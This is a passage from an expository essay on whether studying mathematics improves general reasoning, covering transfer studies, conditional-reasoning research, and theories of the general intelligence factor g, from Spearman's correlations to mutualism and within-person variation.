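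The groups had similar aptitude scores at entry, but selection could still have affected the result, because students chose how many mathematics courses to take and those whose reasoning was already developing fastest may have chosen more. The conditional test was also short and consisted of variants of the Wason selection task. In the original version, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and people must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, and only about 10% of people get it right. Some psychologists think that most people pick the cards that the wording makes seem relevant and barely reason. If so, higher scores may not show that students' logic improved.

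### From algebra to physics but not back

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, studied what happens when pupils learn the same mathematics in two forms. In algebra, pupils learn about arithmetic progressions, sequences that grow by a fixed amount. If the first term is *a*₁ and the fixed amount is *d*, then the *n*th term is *a*₁ + (*n* − 1)*d*. In physics, they learn about objects that speed up at a constant rate, which obey the same formula.

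- A boy gets a weekly allowance of 50 cents from his sixth birthday, and it rises by 25 cents every birthday. At 15 he gets 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents.
- A train travels at 30 metres per second at the start of the third second and gains 5 metres per second every second. At the end of the ninth second it travels at 30 + 7 × 5 = 65 metres per second.

In a 1985 pilot study, eleventh-graders who had learned arithmetic progressions used the method on 72% of new algebra problems and 72% of unfamiliar physics problems. Pupils who had learned constant acceleration used their method on all of the physics problems but none of the algebra problems.

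The pilot used existing school classes, so the algebra and physics pupils may have differed in other ways. Bassok and Holyoak therefore taught 12 ninth-graders individually. The pupils came from one accelerated science programme and had studied neither topic, so their earlier choice of subject could not explain the result. They took a pretest and thought aloud while solving the problems. Those taught algebra usually saw at once that their equations fitted the physics problems. Across the three experiments, only one physics pupil transferred the method to algebra, and that pupil worked by analogy.

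Abstract teaching carries over to concrete cases more easily than the reverse because of the conditions pupils learn for using a method. A pupil who has learned arithmetic progressions has seen the formula applied to savings, metal rods and theatre seats, with variables that stand for nothing in particular. This pupil learns to use it roughly whenever a quantity grows by a constant amount, as the speed of a steadily accelerating train does. A physics pupil learns to use the formula when a problem mentions speed, time and constant acceleration, with a unit attached to every number. A problem about a boy's allowance has none of these features, so nothing prompts the physics pupil to try the formula.

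Algebra pupils recognised the physics problems even when all their practice problems had been about money, so varied examples were not essential. They did worse when the physics problems came inside a discussion of motion, probably because this made the problems look like a separate subject. Even within mathematics, people can fail to carry a method from one kind of problem to another. Alan Schoenfeld found that students who could reason deductively in geometry proofs did not do so in construction problems, where they believed trial and error was the right approach.

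The algebra pupils applied a formula to new problems that it fitted exactly, which is valuable but is not the same as becoming better at reasoning. A pupil who can recognise a progression in a problem about a moving train has no obvious advantage in judging a witness or a medical diagnosis.

### A year of advanced school mathematics

Inglis and Simpson, in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study* (2009), compared first-year mathematics students at a British university with students of subjects such as English literature and chemistry. Within the first few lectures, the students took a test of 32 abstract problems. In each, they judged whether a conclusion followed from a fact and a rule such as "if the letter is T, then the number is 7". The mathematicians had higher intelligence scores, so Inglis and Simpson made the two groups' average scores equal by removing the 16 highest-scoring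 mathematicians and the 7 lowest scorers from the other group. The remaining mathematicians still averaged 23.1 correct answers, compared with 20.6 for the others.

Intelligence therefore did not explain the whole difference, and neither did university mathematics, because the students had barely begun it. When 33 of the mathematicians took the test again after a year, their average had risen only from 24.8 to 25.3. Either school mathematics had already improved their reasoning, or people who reason in this way are more likely to choose mathematics.

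Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, tried to decide between these explanations. English pupils can drop mathematics at 16. They recruited pupils from five schools at that point and tested them at the start and end of the school year. The final sample had 44 pupils taking mathematics and 38 taking English literature but not mathematics. The mathematics course contained no logic, and only one of the 929 examination questions set over three years included an explicit "if … then" sentence.

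The two groups reasoned about conditionals equally well at the start. A year later, only the mathematics pupils' reasoning had changed significantly. The last column of the table gives the change, in standard deviations, in how often the mathematics pupils accepted each inference from the rule "if T, then 7".

| Inference | Fact given | Conclusion | Valid? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | T | 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
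| Denial of the antecedent | Not T | Not 7 | No | −0.61 |
| Affirmation of the consequent | 7 | T | No | −0.47 |
| Modus tollens | Not 7 | Not T | Yes | −0.45 |

The first three changes are improvements. The fourth is a mistake, because a number other than 7 does rule out a T. Overall the pupils moved about half a standard deviation closer to textbook logic, but 0.88 standard deviations closer to an interpretation psychologists call defective, which treats an "if" rule as irrelevant when its first part is not known to be true. Attridge and Inglis suggest that school algebra teaches this habit. Solving an equation means assuming something and working forwards from it, and pupils rarely have to work backwards from a false conclusion until they meet proof by contradiction.

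The mathematics pupils started with higher scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Attridge and Inglis adjusted for both scores and for earlier examination grades, and the effect remained. This is better evidence against selection than the earlier studies offered, though pupils who choose mathematics may be the ones ready to benefit from it. They may also have taken more science than the literature pupils, in which case some of the gain could come from studying physics.

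Inglis, Attridge and others later extended the work to Cyprus and to university students, with follow-ups of up to two years, and Inglis and Attridge published a book on it in 2016. Summarising this research in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) report that mathematics students became more likely to reject the two invalid inferences. A second study confirmed that English pupils became less likely to accept modus tollens.

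The improvement was also limited to abstract problems. In Attridge's thesis, mathematics students' performance did not change on conditional problems with realistic content, or on a test of whether people judge arguments by their logic or by how believable their conclusions are. The students also reasoned differently about "T only if 7" and "if T, then 7", which are logically equivalent. Even within mathematics, knowledge of the subject matters: in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025) link success to the ability to think of specific cases and sort them correctly.

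### From first-year students to professors

Cresswell and Speelman gave ten well-known reasoning problems, with eleven answers in all, to 197 people at an Australian university, ranging from first-year students with weak school mathematics to research mathematicians. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly.

| Problem | Weak first-years | Standard first-years | Advanced first-years | Advanced second-years | Academics |
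|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task | 5 | 4 | 12 | 39 | 37 |
| Two drivers | 16 | 19 | 56 | 64 | 73 |
| Jack looking at Anne | 19 | 19 | 29 | 48 | 53 |
| Two hospitals | 32 | 48 | 44 | 52 | 47 |

In the drivers problem, people compare a car that travels 100 miles at a steady 50 miles per hour with one that covers half the distance at 45 and half at 55. Calculating the two times shows that the steady car finishes first, so a mathematician's success is near transfer at most. The hospitals problem tests understanding of the law of large numbers, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. This agrees with the Michigan results, because many mathematicians never study sampling.

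The study cannot show whether training in mathematics improves reasoning or better reasoners choose mathematics. Cresswell and Speelman tested each participant only once, and the groups' school results differed before they took any university mathematics. Advanced first-years did not score significantly lower overall than academics with doctorates and, in many cases, decades of experience. That could mean that studying mathematics stops improving reasoning early on, or that most of the difference between the groups existed before university.

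One detail does support a training effect. Attridge and Inglis had predicted that people with the defective interpretation would turn over only the card named in the first half of the rule. Among the academics who got the selection task wrong, 53% made this mistake, compared with 20% of the weakest first-years.

### How large the gains are

The best estimate is that a year of school mathematics raises pupils' scores on abstract "if … then" problems by about half a standard deviation, which would move an average pupil to about the 69th percentile of the group's starting scores. This gain is several times the far-transfer effect of working-memory training, but it applies to only one type of problem, and pupils got worse at one part of it, modus tollens.

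The evidence for a gain in general reasoning is much weaker. In the 2013 study, the mathematics pupils gained 1.0 point on the 18-point version of Raven's matrices and the literature pupils 0.4. The difference, about 0.2 standard deviations, is too small to distinguish from no effect in a study of 82 pupils. A small general benefit is possible, but the research so far can be explained without one.

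Courses that teach reasoning directly may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared critical thinking classes with other philosophy classes in a field experiment with 397 undergraduates. Michael Bishop told Florida State University that the improvements were large and lasted. He helped develop the theory behind the course, so replication elsewhere would be useful. In the critical thinking classes, students first settled on the right way to approach a type of problem, then practised recognising the full range of cases where it applies. Ordinary mathematics teaching gives pupils many methods but much less practice at recognising where they apply outside mathematics.

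## The general factor in human abilities

The English pupils who chose advanced mathematics were better at Raven's matrices from the start, although those puzzles contain no numbers. More generally, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common, such as defining words and imagining how an object would look if turned around. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) cites hundreds of studies that found it and suggests it may be the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and each proposed cause has different implications for how improving one ability would affect a person's others.

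### Spearman's schoolboys

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) collected the rankings of boys at a preparatory school in four subjects and adjusted them for age. One of the subjects, "English," covered all the lessons taught in English, including history and geography. He also obtained a ranking of the boys' musical talent and measured how small a difference in pitch each could hear. The figures for pitch and music come only from the 22 boys who took music lessons, because practice greatly affects hearing for pitch.

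| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

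All the correlations are positive, and their order is nearly the same in every column. Spearman concluded that the six activities share one "common fundamental Function", and that each also depends on something specific to itself. If he was right, the correlation between any two activities is the product of their separate correlations with the common function, so any two columns should be proportional. The ratio of the correlation with pitch to the correlation with music is 1.05 for classics and 1.06 for English, a good match, but 0.88 for mathematics, which fits less well.

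Spearman also corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, and he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman each shoot two rounds at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Because they were aiming at the same numbers, the corrected correlation between their hits should have been 1. The observed correlation was 0.52, and the man's two rounds correlated at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected value was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.

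After correction, classics correlated with general intelligence at 0.99, French at 0.92, English at 0.90, mathematics at 0.86 and music at 0.70. These figures are rough. The groups were small, and some of Spearman's other corrected correlations exceeded 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

### How a table of correlations becomes one factor

An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a large group of adults takes four tests, with these correlations.

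| | Mathematics | Vocabulary | Patterns | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Vocabulary | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Patterns | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rotation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Variance measures how widely people's scores differ. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which gives the four tests a total variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that accounts for the largest share of this total.

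We can find the weights by repetition, starting with a weight of 1 for every test. Each test's new weight is the sum of the figures in its row, each multiplied by the weight of that column's test. Mathematics gets 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.3, and so does the patterns test, while vocabulary and rotation each get 2.0. A second round with these weights gives 5.05 and 4.24. After a few more rounds the proportions stop changing, at 1 to 0.83, and every round multiplies all the weights by 2.16. That multiplier, called the eigenvalue, is the variance the component accounts for, so its share of the total variance is 2.16 / 4, or 54%.

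A test's loading is its correlation with the component, and the squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the component accounts for.

| Test | Loading | Loading squared |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Vocabulary | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Patterns | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Rotation | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The squared loadings again add up to 2.16. In this group, one number per person accounts for 64% of the differences in mathematics scores but only 44% of the differences in vocabulary scores.

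According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the share is usually between 40% and 60% for real sets of mental tests. The same calculation on Spearman's table gives 68%, with a loading of 0.80 for mathematics. The share is probably high partly because four of the six measures were rankings in school subjects. Psychologists more often use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variance unique to each test.

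Psychologists call the resulting dimension the general factor, or *g*. It summarises the shared correlations, but psychologists dispute whether it also causes them. Finding it adds no evidence of a cause beyond the correlations themselves. Kovacs and Conway point out that a general factor with positive loadings must mathematically exist whenever all the correlations in a table are positive.

### Three layers of ability

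Spearman's first model had only *g* and a specific factor for each test. It soon proved inadequate because some tests cluster. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone instead proposed several uncorrelated "primary mental abilities". But these abilities turned out to correlate, and a general factor was needed to explain the correlations.

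Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which working-memory training was meant to improve, from crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already learned. The model he developed with John Horn had no general factor at the top. In a 1993 survey of many factor-analytic studies, John Carroll arranged abilities in three layers: many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as fluid and crystallised intelligence in the middle, and *g* at the top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, now widely used, combines the two.

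Mathematical abilities appear in more than one place in this hierarchy. Carroll put quantitative reasoning under fluid intelligence, while remembered facts and practised arithmetic are closer to crystallised intelligence. Kovacs and Conway note that test designers often classify number-series problems as numerical, although scores on them correlate strongly with scores on pattern puzzles. In one of their examples, the person must choose what follows 2, 4, 8 from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Doubling gives 16, which is not an option, so the person has to find another rule. If the differences grow by 2 each time, the answer is 14.

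Fluid intelligence is statistically very close to *g*. In a review of 14 studies, the two were indistinguishable in the three studies with the largest or nearly adequate samples, and correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 in the rest. Mathematical reasoning about unfamiliar problems is therefore likely to load strongly on *g*. A single mathematics test will load less strongly than fluid intelligence as a whole, because its scores also reflect measurement error and particular topics. Spearman's corrected figure of 0.86 is consistent with this, but it comes from one school in 1904 and is not a good estimate for people today.

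### One common cause

The simplest explanation is that something in each person affects performance on every test. Spearman called it mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the best-known later defender of *g*, described it as a "source of variance in performance" and thought it reflected a property such as the speed of mental operations, not a process like memory or learning. Researchers have proposed many physical explanations for *g*, but none accounts for most of it. Kovacs and Conway report that one promising measure, the condition of the brain's white matter, explains about 10% of it.

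If a common cause is responsible, training in mathematics alone should improve whatever is specific to mathematics and leave other abilities unchanged, unless the training also changes the cause. Gains from a change in the cause should be proportional to the loadings. If the loadings in the invented example measure the strength of the cause's effect on each ability, a rise in *g* that improved mathematics by 0.80 standard deviations would also improve vocabulary by 0.66. A researcher who found a large gain in mathematics and none in vocabulary could conclude that the training had not raised *g*.

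### Thomson's overlapping samples

Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without a factor common to all the tests. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, argued that Spearman's cases did not contradict the existence of a common element, "but neither are they inconsistent with its non-existence". He demonstrated this with dice. If two scores are each the total of ten dice, and five of those dice count towards both, the scores will correlate at 0.5 over many throws. With enough overlapping groups of dice, the correlations can form an orderly table like Spearman's even though no die counts towards every score.

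In Thomson's sampling theory, each mental test draws on a sample of the mind's many small elements, which he called bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If all bonds contribute equally and independently, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by √(*n*₁*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of bonds the two tests use. Thorndike, who had explained transfer between tasks by their identical elements, proposed a similar theory of intelligence in 1927.

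Training should have similar effects in the bonds model. If practice improves each of the ten bonds behind a mathematics test by one point, the mathematics score rises by ten points, and the score on a test that shares five of those bonds rises by five. Practice that builds new bonds useful only for mathematics will not raise other scores, just as SF's use of running times to memorize digits helped him only with digits.

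*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to the sampling theory. First, some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although they presumably use few bonds. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while remembering digits forwards correlates only modestly with remembering them backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes severely impairs one ability and spares others, although the theory implies general harm. These objections count most against the version in which tests draw their bonds at random. Statisticians have proved that correlations alone cannot distinguish a sampling model from a general-factor model.

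### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because each one helps the others develop. A better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory. They borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit one another:

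d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i* grow. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the help from all the other abilities.

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and gave every person limits that were unrelated across abilities. When the abilities did not help one another, the correlations were close to zero. When every *M* was 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A third simulation gave almost the same results as the second, although its abilities did not interact and their limits were correlated, as they would be under a common cause. A good fit to a one-factor model is therefore not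 evidence that a single cause exists.

The equation also predicts the effects of training. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. With the simulation's 16 abilities and *M* of 0.05, training that permanently raised the limit on mathematics by one point would eventually raise mathematics by 1.14 points and each other ability by 0.19, or a sixth as much. Gains from training that raised only the current level would fade, because in this model the final levels do not depend on where an ability started.

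How far gains in mathematics spread depends on how much mathematics helps other abilities, which cannot be determined from its loading on the general factor. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues first had one ability strongly influence all the others, then had all the others strongly influence it. It had the highest loading both times. If mathematics mostly benefits from other abilities rather than helping them, training it would do little for them. Van der Maas and colleagues warned that training working memory or mental speed might not raise general intelligence, despite their high correlations with it, and later trials of working-memory training were consistent with this warning.

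### Shared bottlenecks

In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, solving a test problem requires several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of content, such as words or shapes. Others, called executive processes, are needed for many kinds of problem, and include keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong answer. No single process has to be used in every test. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain, the widely shared processes produce correlations between all the tests, and the specific ones make tests with similar content correlate more strongly with each other.

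This resembles Thomson's theory, except that strengths can make up for weaknesses only within one kind of process. Solving a problem requires meeting the demands on every kind, so the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. Suppose someone has a 0.6 chance of meeting the attention demands of a mathematics problem and a 0.8 chance of meeting its mathematical demands. The chance of solving it is 0.48. Perfect mathematical training would raise the second figure to 1 and the chance of solving the problem to 0.60 at most. It would not help with a vocabulary problem that had the same attention demands and a 0.8 chance of meeting its vocabulary demands, so that chance would stay at 0.48. If the chance of meeting the attention demands rose from 0.6 to 0.8 instead, the chance of solving either problem would rise to 0.64.

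Under this theory, mathematics training helps with other subjects only to the extent that it improves executive processes. The benefit should also be greater for people with weak executive processes, because those processes limit their performance.

The theory also implies that tests will correlate more strongly among people with lower overall ability, because weak attention affects all their scores. Kovacs and Conway (2019) treat this pattern as established, but van der Maas and colleagues judged in 2006 that studies did not find it consistently, so it supports the theory moderately at best.

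The theories are not mutually exclusive. Kovacs and Conway doubt mutualism mainly because they find strong transfer between distant abilities implausible, but they think mutualism could explain how related skills become clusters. Van der Maas and colleagues say a full explanation may need a common factor, overlapping samples and mutualism.

### An index can predict without being a cause

One argument for a real general ability is that different sets of tests lead to the same *g*. Krakauer cites a 2004 study in which the general factors from separately designed test batteries correlated above 0.95. If *g* depended on which tests a psychologist chose, the factors should have differed more.

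This is good evidence that *g* is not arbitrary, but the rival theories can explain it too. In a large and varied battery, the specific abilities mostly cancel out, which leaves the widely shared processes that Kovacs and Conway describe. In Thomson's theory, two large batteries would draw on much the same bonds.

The other main argument is practical. People with higher *g* tend to do better at school and at work, and Krakauer calls it a strong predictor of both. Kovacs and Conway accept that *g* is predictive but compare it with socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and occupation. High socioeconomic status doesn't cause a high income, because income is part of the index, but the index can still predict a person's health or their children's schooling. Van der Maas and colleagues likewise see nothing wrong with using *g* for prediction. According to the *Introduction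 to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), specific abilities improve long-term forecasts beyond what general intelligence provides.

Whether *g* is a cause or an index matters little to an employer choosing between applicants, who only needs the correlation to hold, but it matters a great deal when the employer wants to know whether a mathematics course will make current staff better at other work. If *g* is an index, a higher mathematics score could raise a person's measured *g* slightly without improving anything else, just as a pay rise increases someone's socioeconomic status without giving them a degree.

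Evidence from brain damage counts against a single ability that everyone uses for every task. Damage to the frontal lobes often severely impairs fluid reasoning but leaves vocabulary and general knowledge intact, and other injuries affect verbal and spatial ability separately. This objection applies only partly to Jensen's version of *g*, because he thought researchers could find *g* only by comparing many people. Kovacs and Conway agree, and add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no *g*, because there would be nobody to compare them with.

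## Why correlated abilities need not rise together

An employer who has read about the correlations between mental tests might reason as follows before paying for a mathematics course.

1. Among people who have taken tests of both abilities, those who are better at mathematics tend to be better at writing reports.
2. The course raised this employee's mathematics score.
3. Therefore the employee now writes better reports, or soon will.

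Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The first compares different people at one time, and the second describes a change in one person. The argument also needs the premise that the course raised the mathematics score by improving something that report writing also depends on. A gain on one task may not extend even to a similar one. The student SF's digit span increased enormously, but his span for letters did not.

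### One point on test X

The simplest model of two correlated tests has one shared ability and two separate ones:

X = *g* + *u* and Y = *g* + *v*

Here *g* is whatever helps with both tests, *u* is whatever helps only with X, and *v* is whatever helps only with Y. The example works whether *g* is one cause or several shared processes. Suppose that *g*, *u* and *v* vary independently among people, each with a variance of 1. X and Y then each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is the variance of *g*, which is 1. The correlation is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5.

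The regression line that predicts Y from X has a slope of 1/2, the covariance divided by the variance of X. So if one person scores a point higher than another on X, we should expect that person to score half a point higher on Y. On average, half of the extra point on X comes from *g* and half from *u*, and only *g* also counts towards Y.

Now suppose that training raises one person's X by a point. The effect on Y depends on how it did so.

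| What the training raised | Rise in X | Rise in Y |
|---|---|---|
| *g* by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *u* by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *g* by 0.5 and *u* by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The regression forecast is right only in the last row, where *g* and *u* contribute to the training gain in the same proportions as they contribute to differences among people. If a share *p* of the gain in X comes from *g*, Y rises by *p*. We cannot calculate *p* from the table of scores, because *p* depends on the training and the scores were measured before it.

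Recalculating the correlation after the training may not show whether *g* or *u* rose. If everyone gains exactly one point on either, the correlation stays at 0.5. Uneven training does change the correlation. If some people train much more than others, so that the variance of *u* doubles, it falls to about 0.41. If the variance of *g* doubles instead, it rises to about 0.67.

A stronger correlation does not solve the problem. If *g* had a variance of 9 and *u* and *v* still had variances of 1, X and Y would correlate at 0.9, and the regression would predict a rise of 0.9 in Y for each one-point rise in X. Training that raised only *u* would still leave Y unchanged. A correlation of 0.9 means that people have differed little in *u* so far, but it does not rule out raising *u* a great deal.

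### Gains from retesting

Researchers can learn more from a large set of tests by correlating the tests' gains with their *g* loadings. Arthur Jensen called this the method of correlated vectors. If *g* alone rose, the gains should be proportional to the loadings. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a rise of half a standard deviation in *g* alone would raise the scores by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations, and the gains would correlate with the loadings at +1.

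*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), a meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and others, applied the method to 64 studies in which people took a set of intelligence tests twice. The more strongly a test loaded on *g*, the less people gained from taking it again (a correlation of −1). The meta-analysis concluded that the gains were specific to the tests and had nothing to do with *g*.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose retaking the four tests raises *g* by 0.2 standard deviations, and familiarity with the questions adds another 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 to the four scores. The scores then rise by 0.21, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.45 in total, and these gains correlate with the loadings at exactly −1 even though *g* has risen. Ashton and Lee made a related criticism in a 2005 paper, whose conclusions the blogger Dienekes (2005) quotes. They showed that the two lists can be uncorrelated even when *g*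 is strongly involved, and that the loadings depend heavily on which tests the researcher chose.

Wicherts (2017) later argued, in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, that the method can give nonsensical results when used on single questions. Te Nijenhuis and a co-author defended their work, and Wicherts replied in *This (method) is (not) fine* that correcting for sampling error and unreliable measures could not fix the method. The 64 retest studies compared whole tests, so Ashton and Lee's objection matters more for them than Wicherts's.

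In *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* (Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues, 2015), 477 psychology students took four intelligence tests twice, four weeks apart. In between, one randomly chosen group did 18 practice sessions on memory tasks, another did 18 on speed and attention tasks, and a third did no practice. All three groups improved by about the same amount, so the practice had not added to the gains.

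Estrada and colleagues then asked whether a rise in one common factor could explain the gains. The third column below gives the estimated gain in points for all students combined. The last column gives the gains expected if the common factor alone had produced them, given the gain on the spatial test.

| Test | Loading relative to the spatial test | Actual gain | Gain expected from the factor alone |
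|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 0.21 | 2.72 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.61 | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.70 |

Three of the tests came fairly close to the expected pattern, but abstract reasoning was far from it, and a model in which only the common factor changed fitted the data badly. The students ranked almost the same on the factor both times, with a correlation of at least 0.97, but as in the example with X and Y, this did not show which ability had improved.

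A weakness of the study is that everyone answered the odd-numbered questions the first time and the even-numbered ones the second time. If the even-numbered questions on abstract reasoning were harder, they would have hidden a real gain. The result is still good evidence against assuming that when several test scores rise, whatever the tests measure in common has risen too.

### Gains from schooling

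A few weeks of practice may be too little to change a general ability, but years of school are more likely to do so. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised scores by roughly one to five IQ points (the standard deviation is 15). The studies went beyond comparing educated and uneducated people. Between 1955 and 1972, for example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Brinch and Galloway used these differences in timing to study more than 100,000 men who took an intelligence test at 19, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school.

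IQ tests combine many kinds of question, so a higher score could reflect a rise in *g* or separate improvements in skills such as vocabulary and memory. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to distinguish these possibilities using data from 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11. The participants took ten varied tests at about age 70. The researchers controlled for the childhood score and compared three models of how years of education might be connected to the later scores.

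| Model | Education is linked to | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| A | *g* only | 53,515 |
| B | *g*, and two tests directly | 53,506 |
| C | seven tests directly, and not *g* | 53,496 |

Model C had the lowest, and therefore best, score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Its strongest link was between education and memory for stories. It included no link between education and a test in which people sort a mixed series of letters and numbers, although scores on the two tests correlated at 0.40. Longer schooling was associated with a lasting gain in only one of the two correlated abilities.

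The evidence for model C over model B is weaker than the table suggests. Other measures of fit were almost the same for all three models. When Ritchie and colleagues adjusted each test separately for the childhood score, C beat B by less than two AIC points, which they called marginal. They had only one childhood test, and nearly sixty years passed between the two measurements, so a general benefit at age 20 could have faded by 70. The gains were also not narrow, since they appeared on seven of the ten tests. A pupil who improves at many of the things school teaches may look much like one whose *g* has risen.

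Ritchie and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of schoolchildren that is closer to the employer's question. The school a child attended affected scores in mathematics and English but was unrelated to processing speed, working memory or reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

### Gains from one generation to the next

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by about three IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. A person who scored 100 by 1950 standards would have scored well below 100 by 1990 standards, but few people think their grandparents were that much less intelligent.

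The tests may have changed in meaning. A test has measurement invariance if two people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score, whichever generation they belong to. If schools begin to teach number series, a young adult may do better on questions about them than an equally able person tested thirty years earlier, and the test will then exaggerate the gain in reasoning.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) analysed five datasets. Three were Dutch, covering adults' scores from 1967 to 1999, aptitude tests from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Wicherts and colleagues fitted the same factor model to the older and younger groups and found that the same level of ability did not predict the same scores in both. Some tests, though not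 all, favoured one generation by a similar amount at every level of ability.

This shows that not all of the rise was in the abilities the tests were designed to measure, though some of it may have been. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) found a correlation of −0.38 between *g* loadings and generational gains, using five papers and 16,663 people, which is much weaker than the −1 for retesting. The result depends on the method of correlated vectors, so it is little evidence of how much *g* itself rose.

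### Differences between people and changes within one

The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that his field relies too much on comparisons between people. A pattern found across many people is guaranteed to hold within each of them only if everyone shares the same pattern, and if that pattern and each person's average scores stay the same over time. Statisticians call a process that meets both conditions ergodic. Learning breaks the second condition because it changes a person's average scores.

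Fast typists, for example, usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice. But any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Speed and accuracy are therefore positively correlated across typists but negatively correlated within each typist.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks measured working memory, memory for lists and pairs, and the speed of comparing two items. For each person, they calculated how the nine scores rose and fell together from day to day, then compared this with how the scores varied together across people.

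Each of the 101 individual patterns differed from the pattern among people by more than chance would explain, and the individual patterns also differed from one another. Schmiedek and colleagues measured how evenly the strongest single dimension drew on the nine tasks, with a maximum score of 3. The score was 2.93 for differences among people but 2.08 for daily changes within a person. After they removed gradual trends such as improvement with practice, the within-person score fell to 1.06. They also tried to predict a person's score on one task from that person's other eight scores the same day. With the trends removed, equations based on differences among people did no better for almost every task than guessing the person's own average.

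Everyone practised all nine tasks, so their scores could rise together gradually over the months even if practice at one task did not help with another. The same could happen with a language model trained on several subjects at once.

Practice also changed what the tasks measured. Before the 100 days, working memory correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning on a separate intelligence test, depending on how fast the items appeared. Afterwards the correlations were 0.50 to 0.68. People had probably developed different tricks for the memory tasks, which added to the variance of *u* in the earlier example.

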